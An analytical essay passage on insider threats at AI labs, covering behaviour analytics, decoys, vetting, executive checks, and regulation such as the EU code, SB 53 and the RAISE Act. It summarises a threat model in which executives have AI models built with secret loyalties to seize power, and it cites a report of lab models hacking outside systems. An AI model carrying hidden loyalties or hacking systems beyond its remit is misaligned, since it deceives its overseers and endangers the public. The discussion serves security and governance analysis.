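A log alert has one advantage over a failed polygraph because it points to a particular event. If an engineer opened another team's checkpoint, an investigator can look for a ticket or ask that team. The National Research Council noted that doctors sometimes use imperfect screening tests because a better follow-up test exists, but that no such test exists for the polygraph. If a follow-up check cleared 95% of the innocent people and none of the spies, the 640 false accusations in the smaller example would fall to 32.

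### Behavior analytics at Google

Behavior analytics software learns how people normally work and flags unusual activity. The best public evidence from a real company is *Facade* (Kantchelian, Neo and colleagues, 2024), which describes a system that Google has used since 2018.

Facade has one neural network that represents an employee by the people she works with, based on meetings, code reviews and shared managers. Another represents a document or other resource by the people who have recently opened it. Each network produces a list of numbers, which we can treat as an arrow, and the suspicion score depends on the angle θ between the two arrows:

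score = 1 − cos θ

Google's detection system gives a low score to a document that an employee's close colleagues often read and a high score to one that only an unrelated department reads. Google trains the system on real accesses, which it assumes are nearly all innocent, and on artificial mismatches between employees and resources, so the system doesn't need examples of past thefts.

To test Facade, fifteen Google employees spent two weeks acting as attackers, using their ordinary accounts. They looked for sensitive information outside their normal work, in some cases unpublished AI research, source code and model weights. If analysts had investigated the ten people Facade ranked highest each day, they would have found three or four of the fifteen. That is remarkable in a company with more than 100,000 employees, but they would have missed the other eleven or twelve. They would also have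 investigated about 140 people over the two weeks, roughly 97% of whom had no part in the exercise.

These results rest on the assumption that an analyst always recognizes an attacker once an investigation starts. The volunteers were also told to look outside their own area, which is the behavior Facade is designed to detect. Kantchelian and colleagues acknowledge that Facade can't detect someone misusing files directly related to their job. It would probably have had difficulty detecting Linwei Ding, because his job at Google authorized him to read much of what he took. Facade also doesn't cover machine accounts or AI agents.

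Facade is most useful for monitoring access that least privilege would forbid. A lab could let researchers read widely and use such a system to check for unusual reading afterward. That would be a reasonable compromise for ordinary design documents but a poor one for model weights, because the alert may arrive after the weights have been copied.

### Results from invented companies

Most published detection methods have a weaker test behind them. Researchers rarely get access to real employee logs, so many use a synthetic dataset from CERT, the Carnegie Mellon center. A common measure of success is the F1 score, which combines precision (the share of alerts that are correct) with recall (the share of attacks detected):

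F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

*OrgForge-IT* (Flynt, 2026) reports that existing methods average 0.99 out of 1 on the CERT data but 0.83 on a newer simulated dataset. The CERT scores are probably so high because the innocent employees in that data behave too predictably, as Kantchelian and colleagues suggest. Real people change projects, help friends and open the wrong file.

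*A Hybrid Insider Threat Detection Framework Combining Multi-Agent Simulation, Layered SIEM Correlation* (2026) reports cutting false alarms on CERT data from about 80 a day to six by requiring more evidence before raising an alert. The researchers left testing on real company logs to future work.

Flynt built a fictional company with three insiders and asked ten language models to find them in 51 days of records. Some models reached equally accurate final verdicts but differed about a hundredfold in how often they raised false alarms along the way. In one scenario, an attacker tricked an employee over the phone and then logged in as that employee. The weaker models noticed the attack but misclassified the victim. A rule that required two separate warning signs missed a careless employee who had put a password in code, because that mistake left only one sign.

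Even in this dataset, misconduct is much easier to detect than it would be at a real company. About one record in 27 was part of an insider's misconduct, compared with roughly one event in 400,000 in Google's exercise.

Language models may still help analysts follow up on alerts. *Rising From the Ashes* (2026) suggests that AI agents could read an employee's activity and explain why an event looks suspicious, since current systems produce far more false positives than analysts can review. This is still a proposal, and a fluent explanation of a false alarm could make an innocent employee look guiltier, so a lab should first measure how often the explanations are right.

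Industry surveys are no substitute for such measurements. Kantchelian and colleagues repeat a survey finding that the share of companies with between 20 and 41 insider incidents rose from 53% in 2018 to 67% in 2022. A company that buys better monitoring will find more incidents even if its employees behave as before. Surveys also miss undetected thefts and may count a mistyped email address the same as espionage. Surveys by sellers of monitoring tools have the same bias as vendors' figures on surplus permissions.

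### Outgoing files, marked copies and decoys

Data-loss prevention software inspects files leaving a company and blocks or reports those that look confidential. It is well suited to catching careless mistakes, because someone who attaches the wrong file by accident has not tried to disguise it. Its record against deliberate theft in public cases is mixed. For example, Google noticed Ding's last uploads but missed a year of earlier ones.

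Marked copies help investigators find the source of a leak. A lab can give each reader a slightly different version of a document, for example with small changes in wording or spacing, and compare any leaked copy with its records. But the lab has to see the leaked copy first, so marking does little against someone who secretly passes it to a foreign government. A leaker can also remove wording marks by having a language model paraphrase the text. A match shows whose copy leaked, but someone else may have used that person's account to take it.

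A decoy, or honeypot, is a file or system that nobody needs for their work, such as a folder of fake model weights, so opening it is suspicious. People still open decoys by accident or out of curiosity, so the lab has to decide how many openings justify an investigation.

Suppose an innocent employee has a 2% chance of opening any given decoy in a year, an insider has a 50% chance, and each opening is independent. In a lab of 4,000, the results would be:

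| Decoys | Openings needed for an alert | Chance of flagging an insider | Innocent employees flagged a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 75% | About 158 |
| 2 | 2 | 25% | About 2 |
| 5 | 2 | 81% | About 15 |

Requiring two openings protects innocent people but misses most insiders unless the lab also adds decoys. Here the lab does best with five decoys and two openings. *When Suspicion Adds Up* (2026), a mathematical analysis of this choice, finds that a higher threshold can lose its advantage once the number of decoys and the length of monitoring are adjusted to catch the same share of insiders. A curious person who opens one decoy may well open another, so the real false-alarm rate could be higher than in the table. An AI agent searching for a missing checkpoint could open all five in seconds. I would want field data before relying on decoys as more than a reason to investigate, but very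 little is public.

Alerts around resignation improve the odds by narrowing the search. If 600 of the lab's 4,000 employees leave in a year, only about 50 at any time are in their last 30 days, the period in which CERT found so many thefts. Investigators can examine 50 people much more carefully than 4,000. The alerts still come too late to stop someone who copies files before resigning, as xAI says Xuechen Li did.

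Colleagues notice things that software can't, such as a recorder behind a television, but they can also suspect the wrong person. *HBEE* (2026), a simulation in which language models play the staff of an invented company, suggests that an insider who adapts can make innocent colleagues look more suspicious. It also warns that apparent signs of disloyalty may come from illness, family trouble, a new role or neurodivergence. It recommends using such signs only to decide what a human should investigate, never to punish anyone automatically.

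### Vetting before and after hiring

A background check confirms an applicant's identity, education and past jobs, and looks for criminal records. It can catch an applicant who lies carelessly, but it works less well against someone using a real person's stolen identity. In 2024 the security training company KnowBe4 disclosed that it had hired a North Korean who used a stolen identity. He had passed a background check and four video interviews, and the company caught him when his new work laptop began loading malware.

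AI makes such deception easier, and Anthropic reported in August 2025 that fraudsters were using it to create false identities. A lab can respond by meeting new employees in person, checking their identity documents on the spot and calling former employers on phone numbers it looks up itself. These steps are a small burden for a job with access to model weights, but they don't help against a malicious applicant who uses their real name and has a clean past.

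The most useful data on how many spies are already disloyal when they are hired come from PERSEREC, a US defense research center for personnel security. *The Expanding Spectrum of Espionage by Americans, 1947–2015* (Herbig, 2017) covers 209 Americans involved in espionage-related offenses, 67 of whom began in 1990 or later. Of those 67, 60% volunteered and 40% were recruited. Foreign intelligence services recruited 60% of the recruits, or about 24% of the 67, and family or friends recruited the rest.

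An applicant planted by a foreign service would probably fall within that 24%, but foreign services may have approached many of those people after they were hired. Many of the recent group had also probably worked for years before they turned, since about 84% were at least 30 when they began spying and half were 40 or older. Montes, however, had agreed to help Cuba before she joined the Defense Intelligence Agency. Planted agents may also be better at avoiding discovery, which would make them look rarer than they are.

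The figures are therefore a reason to prioritize continued attention to existing staff over stricter checks on applicants. The History News Network's account of PERSEREC's 2002 study appears to support the same priority. AI researchers are often younger and change jobs more often than government employees, so the proportions at a lab could be quite different.

Continuous evaluation repeats records checks after hiring to find new arrests, large debts or unexplained wealth. These are weak signals. In Herbig's recent group, money was a motive for only 28%, and 68% received no payment. Most people in debt never steal anything, so a lab might prevent more harm by helping an employee through a financial crisis than by investigating them.

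Government clearances require a much deeper investigation than a private employer can carry out. But a US company can't get one for an employee without a government sponsor, and the employee generally has to be a US citizen. Montes and the insiders at Los Alamos and the CIA all had clearances. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) lists vetting adapted to sensitive AI work among the projects that governments and labs could develop together, though not among the ten priorities its experts ranked as most important.

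### The labs' internal-risk teams

Anthropic has recruited from the US intelligence community for "internal risk" roles that monitor its own staff, according to *OpenAI reportedly hires from the CIA as foreign spies target AI labs* (Constantin, 2026). In its stock-market filing, Anthropic says it has been "targeted by individuals seeking employment under false identities" and expects this to continue. It also warns that states and competitors could pressure employees after they join. Companies have a legal incentive to list every serious risk in such filings, but the statement that applicants have already used false identities is more informative than a general warning.

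Anthropic's job advertisement for an *Insider Risk Investigator, Technical & Human Intelligence* describes the daily work in more detail. The investigator analyzes logs and alerts from data-loss prevention and behavior analytics, interviews employees, and uses Claude to speed up the analysis. The team works with the legal and personnel departments. The pay range is $245,000 to $305,000, so follow-up investigations are expensive even before counting the time of the people under investigation.

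OpenAI has also hired from the CIA. In August 2025 it appointed Aristedes Mahairas, who had spent nearly 24 years at the FBI, as global head of corporate security. Counterintelligence experience should help with cases of coercion and recruitment, which ordinary security engineers seldom encounter. None of these companies has published how many alerts its team handles, how many are false or what happens to the people involved. That information would be much better evidence of performance than the investigators' former employers are.

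### Privacy, nationality and the China Initiative

Monitoring can reveal an employee's illness, job search or union activity as easily as a theft. It can also discourage safety staff from raising concerns if they expect an investigator to read their messages. A lab's need to inspect how people use dangerous models is a strong reason to log access to weights, but a much weaker reason to read private conversations. A lab can start with records of access to sensitive files and require a specific reason, approved outside the employee's management chain, before anyone reads messages.

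The hardest dispute is over nationality. The US Justice Department launched the China Initiative in 2018 to pursue economic espionage and trade secret theft for China. Prosecutors also charged academics with hiding Chinese ties from universities or funding agencies, and some prominent cases failed. A judge acquitted Anming Hu of the University of Tennessee in 2021, and prosecutors dropped their case against Gang Chen of MIT in January 2022. The department ended the program a month later. The department's national security chief, Matthew Olsen, said he had found no biased decisions, but that the program had created a harmful perception of bias.

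MIT Technology Review counted 77 cases in 2021 and found that nearly 90% of the defendants were of Chinese heritage. A program that searches for links to China will produce a high share, so this alone doesn't prove bias. The effect on loyal researchers is clearer. Yu Xie and colleagues surveyed 1,304 scientists of Chinese descent at US universities and found that 72% did not feel safe as researchers and 61% had thought about leaving the country. Frightened people may have been more likely to answer, and not everyone who thinks about leaving goes, but even half those rates would be serious.

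AI labs have particular reason to worry about this problem. The think tank MacroPolo found that 38% of the top AI researchers at US institutions in 2022 had earned their first degrees in China, about the same share as had earned them in the United States.

Nowrasteh (2021), in *Espionage, Espionage-Related Crimes, and Immigration*, argues that the benefits of government measures against espionage should exceed their costs. In a hypothetical lab of 4,000 people, 400 are citizens of a rival state, and each of them has a 0.1% chance of being a spy, ten times the chance for everyone else. The expected number of spies is 0.4 among the 400 and 0.36 among the other 3,600. Excluding the 400 would remove about half the risk, but the lab would lose 400 researchers, 99.9% of whom are loyal. The rival state could then put more effort into recruiting the remaining staff.

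Nationality can still be relevant to how a lab protects an employee. A government can threaten an employee's parents if they live within its reach, and the employee may need a confidential way to report the threat and get help. An employee who is treated as a suspect is less likely to ask for that help. Suspicion can also distort polygraph results, since the National Research Council found evidence that truthful members of stigmatized groups may show the responses expected of liars.

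Sometimes the government, rather than the lab, decides which staff get access. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department barred Anthropic from giving any foreign national access to its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models (Fortune, 2026). The order covered the company's non-citizen employees, and Anthropic disabled both models for all users. The law firm Greenberg Traurig advised AI developers to consider whether they need internal controls that check users' nationality. Such a control would have stopped a loyal non-citizen safety researcher from testing the models without restricting a disloyal citizen.

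Where the law allows, a lab can base the depth of vetting on the access a job provides and apply the same vetting to everyone in that job. An American and a Chinese engineer who can both copy the weights would then face the same checks and the same requirement for a second approver. If either triggers an alert, the lab should let them explain the event before it acts, unless waiting would let a theft continue.

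## Outside rules and checks on those who grant access

Administrators, security chiefs and executives can change the controls that apply to everyone else. An administrator can add herself to an access list, a security chief can tell investigators to drop an alert, and a chief executive can fire both of them. Closer vetting may reduce this risk, but the vetting team also works for the chief executive.

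### Checks inside the company

A company can have administrators manage files they can't read. One team runs the storage system, which holds only encrypted weights, and another runs the key management system, which holds no weights. The division fails if a single person can add accounts to both teams.

The company can split its most important key among several people. In a method that the cryptographer Adi Shamir published in 1979, the key K is the starting height of a line with a random slope a:

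f(x) = K + ax

Suppose K is 7 and a is 3. Three key holders receive the values f(1) = 10, f(2) = 13 and f(3) = 16. Any two of them can work out the line and the key. For example, the first two calculate 2 × 10 − 13 = 7. One holder alone can't do this, because many lines pass through a single point. Real systems use very large numbers and a form of arithmetic in which one share reveals nothing about the key. But when the holders combine their shares, some computer briefly has the whole key, so they should combine them inside tamper-resistant hardware.

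Logs are safer if each entry goes immediately to a system that another team runs. Numbering the entries makes a deletion visible, and an alarm can sound if new entries stop arriving. Joshua Schulte deleted log files at the CIA, and a second copy would have preserved them. An administrator who controls the logging software could still stop it from recording certain actions without leaving a gap in the numbers.

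Someone also needs a way in when the normal approval system breaks down. A lab can keep an emergency account whose use immediately alerts several people, including at least one who doesn't report to the person using it. The access ends after a few hours, and a reviewer compares what the person did with the fault they reported. The alert may come too late to prevent copying, but it makes copying in secret harder.

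All these measures depend on the teams being independent. If the people who run storage, keys and logs all report to one security chief, she can order them to cooperate, and even if they report to different executives, the chief executive can. Under Saltzer and Schroeder's O'Hara test, the list of people who can reach a file therefore extends to the top of the company. A check can survive an order from the chief executive only if someone outside management holds a key or a copy of the records. The board could also require its own consent before anyone switches off logging.

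### Executives with exclusive access

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-Enabled Coups*, consider senior executives the most serious insider threat at an AI company. They worry that a few people could use AI far more capable than the models of 2025 to take over a country. The argument has four steps:

1. Anyone seizing power today needs soldiers, officials and employees, who can refuse. Sufficiently capable AI could do their work and obey one person.
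2. As models become more dangerous, companies will restrict access to them. A chief executive could demand an exemption, without monitoring, on grounds such as productivity or legal liability.
3. Once AI can do AI research, fewer human researchers will need the best models, and fewer people will be in a position to notice misuse.
4. An executive could then have the AI build secret loyalties into its successors, so that models sold to governments or armies appear normal but serve that executive.

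This argument is much weaker if AI progress stays gradual. Davidson estimates a 40% chance that software improvements alone would produce three years' worth of progress, at recent rates, in the first four months after AI research becomes fully automated. If that happened, a few months of private access could give someone a huge advantage. The 40% figure is one researcher's estimate.

Davidson and colleagues recommend several controls that also work against ordinary insiders, such as multi-party permission, code review and storing fingerprints of the weights in several places. But they also want companies to share powerful capabilities with employees, auditors and government bodies, which seems to conflict with least privilege. If a lab cuts the number of people with access from 40 to one, fewer people can steal the model, but nobody else with access is left to watch the person who remains.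 A lab can largely avoid the conflict by letting many people use a powerful model through a monitored service and letting nobody, including the chief executive, use it unmonitored.

One objection is that ordinary corporate governance already constrains executives. A board can dismiss the chief executive, investors can sue, employees can resign or report crimes, and prosecutors can bring charges. Davidson and colleagues do not say how many leaders would try to seize power, and their scenario depends on future AI, so it is weak evidence about the people running companies now.

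In November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman, which shows that directors can act against a chief executive. But he returned within a week, after nearly all the employees threatened to leave, and three of the four directors who had removed him left the board. The employees had power over the outcome, but they would have less if AI could replace them. Boards also differ in their independence. Mark Zuckerberg controls a majority of the shareholder votes at Meta, so he can replace directors who oppose him.

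Governance works slowly and depends on directors learning what is happening. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, cites a New York Times report that OpenAI executives dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. If the report is right, the warnings did not reach anyone both willing and able to act on them.

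A company that rejects the coup scenario still has reason to remove its chief executive's access to model weights and administrator powers, because chief executives rarely need either for their work and their accounts are obvious targets for impostors. Davidson and colleagues admit that a powerful leader could undo many of their proposed controls, but they think some, such as government oversight, are beyond one company's power to remove.

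### What the rules require

The four main sets of outside rules differ most in who checks compliance and what a violation costs.

| Rule | Duty concerning insiders | Who checks | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and its code of practice | Protect models against threats that include insiders | European Commission's AI Office | 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |
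| California's SB 53 | Publish and follow a framework that covers protection of unreleased weights | State attorney general | $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act | Publish and follow a safety framework, much as in California | A new office in the state's financial regulator; the attorney general enforces | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| White House accord | None specific to staff access | The company's own team, an outside auditor and a board committee | None |

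A company with $10 billion in annual revenue could face a penalty of up to $300 million in the EU, but only up to $1 million per violation in California.

### The EU code of practice

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI is a voluntary way for companies to show that they comply with the AI Act, which is binding. The European Commission lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the companies that have signed the whole code, while xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta declined to sign, according to Bertuzzi (2025), in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released*. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that companies that don't sign must demonstrate compliance by other means, so Meta still has to comply with the Act.

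Under the European Commission's *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025), each company defines a "Security Goal," which specifies the attackers its security should stop. The goal has to include insiders. The chapter then lists measures for unreleased weights:

- encrypting the weights and keeping a register of where every copy is
- limiting how many people have direct access
- checking the list of authorized people and programs at least every six months
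- running background checks on staff and contractors who could get access to the weights or to the systems that control access

The last measure also covers administrators. The code also calls for independent outside security reviews and for companies to assign responsibility for serious risks "across all organizational levels" (quoted in Future of Life Institute, 2025). Even with these measures, a chief executive can overrule the people responsible.

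Companies have a lot of discretion under the code, since they write their own Security Goal and can replace a listed measure with another that achieves the same objective. The security duties also don't apply to a model less capable than one anyone can download, as METR (2025) notes in a template framework that draws on the code. This exemption makes sense for the weights, since a thief could download a better model, but the company's research secrets may still be worth stealing.

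The Commission's enforcement powers began on August 2, 2026, and include requesting information, accessing models and ordering recalls, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). The Commission has said it will focus on whether companies that signed the code follow it. A document request can show whether a six-monthly access check took place, but it can't easily show whether the reviewer approved everything without reading it.

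### California and New York

California's bill lets companies choose their own controls. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must explain how they protect unreleased weights and then do what they said. The bill sets no particular standards for what they disclose, according to an analysis by a committee of the California State Assembly (2025). A company that honestly described weak protections against insiders could therefore comply, although customers and journalists could criticize it.

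*California SB 53* (2025) requires companies to report critical safety incidents, but it counts unauthorized access to a frontier model's weights as one only if the access results in death or bodily injury. If an employee copied the weights for a foreign government and no one was hurt, the company would not have to report the theft under this part of the law. Companies normally have 15 days to report a qualifying incident.

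SB 53 gives the state some view of internal use. Large developers must send its Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their own use of frontier models, normally every three months. An official who reads these summaries could ask who can use the strongest unreleased model without monitoring. To protect trade secrets and security, companies may redact the versions they publish, according to the law firm ZwillGen. They must keep the full text for five years, according to PolicyRisk's *California SB 53*, so an investigator could later see what they left out.

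Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025, after agreeing with legislators to bring it closer to California's law. The act is due to take effect on January 1, 2027, and gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident. Its new oversight office is part of the Department of Financial Services, which already has a much more specific rule for the banks and insurers it licenses. These companies must limit access to what each job needs, review all permissions at least once a year and promptly remove access when people leave. Each company's highest-ranking executive and security chief must also sign an annual statement on compliance. The RAISE Act doesn't impose these duties on AI developers, but the department has staff who know how to check compliance with them.

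### The White House accord

On September 29, 2026, President Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes its four layers of control. Companies monitor their models, an internal team checks that the monitoring works, an outside auditor or evaluator assesses it independently, and an independent committee of the board receives reports from all of them.

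The accord addresses the behavior of models, not employees' access to them. The first layer covers models' capabilities and alignment, including whether they "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways," as quoted in Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026). An auditor could complete the work without checking how many people can copy the weights.

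The board committee is still a useful check on executives because it lets auditors bypass them. But the accord creates no new legal requirement, and Trump called it only "morally binding." Dario Amodei signed it and described it as "a start," according to Basu.

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the published safety frameworks of twelve AI companies against 65 criteria. Seven companies scored zero on the involvement of internal auditors. The median score for having an executive risk officer was also zero, and the highest was Anthropic's, at 75%. These scores measure only what companies had written down, so some may have had auditors that their frameworks didn't mention.

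### Regimes with inspectors

Nuclear safeguards are a useful comparison because they treat the people in charge as possible thieves. The International Atomic Energy Agency inspects nuclear material in many countries precisely because a government could divert its own stock to weapons. Inspectors examine records, take measurements, and install seals and cameras. They also calculate how much material is missing:

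missing = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

If a plant starts with 500 kilograms, receives 40 and ships 60, inspectors expect to find 480. If they measure 479.2, they have to decide whether the missing 0.8 kilograms is a measurement error or a theft.

This calculation doesn't work for model weights, because copying a file leaves the original in place. An inspector could instead compare the list of approved copies with the copies in the company's storage, and compare each logged read with its approval. These checks would catch undeclared copies inside the company but not copies that have already left it.

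Bank supervision is closer to what an AI lab would need, since examiners deal with records, software and managers' decisions. US supervisors normally examine large banks at least once a year and keep some examiners on site full-time. They can demand internal records, order changes, and remove executives or ban them from banking. No rule in the table above lets a regulator remove the head of an AI company or ban them from the industry.

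Supervisors don't always succeed. The Bank of England supervised Barings but did not stop Nick Leeson. Before Silicon Valley Bank failed in 2023, Federal Reserve examiners had found serious weaknesses but had not made the bank fix them quickly enough. Inspectors at an AI lab would also become insiders with wide access to its secrets. Governments would have to compete with labs to hire people who understand the systems, though a small team could cover every lab because only a few companies train frontier models. I think inspection would be worth these drawbacks for weights and administrator powers, where mistakes are hard to reverse, but not for every research document.

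### What an auditor could test

Much of an audit could use numbers that a well-run lab should already have.

| Measure | How to test it | How the number can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| People with standing access to weights | Trace every group, machine account and administrator that can reach them | Eight people may share one account |
| Sensitive permissions unused for 90 days | Compare permissions with logs | A script that opens every file makes them all look used |
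| Time to remove leavers | Compare payroll dates with the last moment any account, token or key worked | An average hides the worst case |
| Exceptions open past their end date | List every exception and try to use the expired ones | Someone may have extended them all just before the audit |

The auditor should report the slowest case as well as the median time a lab takes to end departing employees' access. If 50 people leave and the lab ends access for 49 of them within ten minutes but leaves one account open for 60 days, the median is still at most ten minutes. One open account can be enough to cause serious damage. Muneeb Akhter allegedly used one to delete 96 databases in about an hour.

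The auditor should also choose what to examine. If 2% of a lab's permissions are out of date, a random sample of 150 has a good chance of including at least one:

1 − 0.98¹⁵⁰ ≈ 95%

Finding no bad permissions in the sample would suggest that they make up less than about 2% of the total. That may be good enough for ordinary files, but a single bad permission to copy weights could be disastrous, so the auditor should check every permission of that kind.

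Regulators or boards could attach limits to these measures. Stelling and colleagues use the term "Key Control Indicators" for measurable signs of whether a safeguard works, and pair them with levels of risk. For example, a framework could require that once a model can carry out serious cyberattacks by itself, no more than 20 people may have any way to access its weights and no exception may stay open past its expiry date. An outsider could check these limits, unlike a promise of "appropriate access controls," which almost any arrangement would satisfy.

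An audit should cover the organization's most senior people. With the board committee's agreement, the auditor could have a senior executive ask an administrator for unlogged access to a dummy set of weights, then check whether the administrator refuses and whether anyone reports the request to the board.
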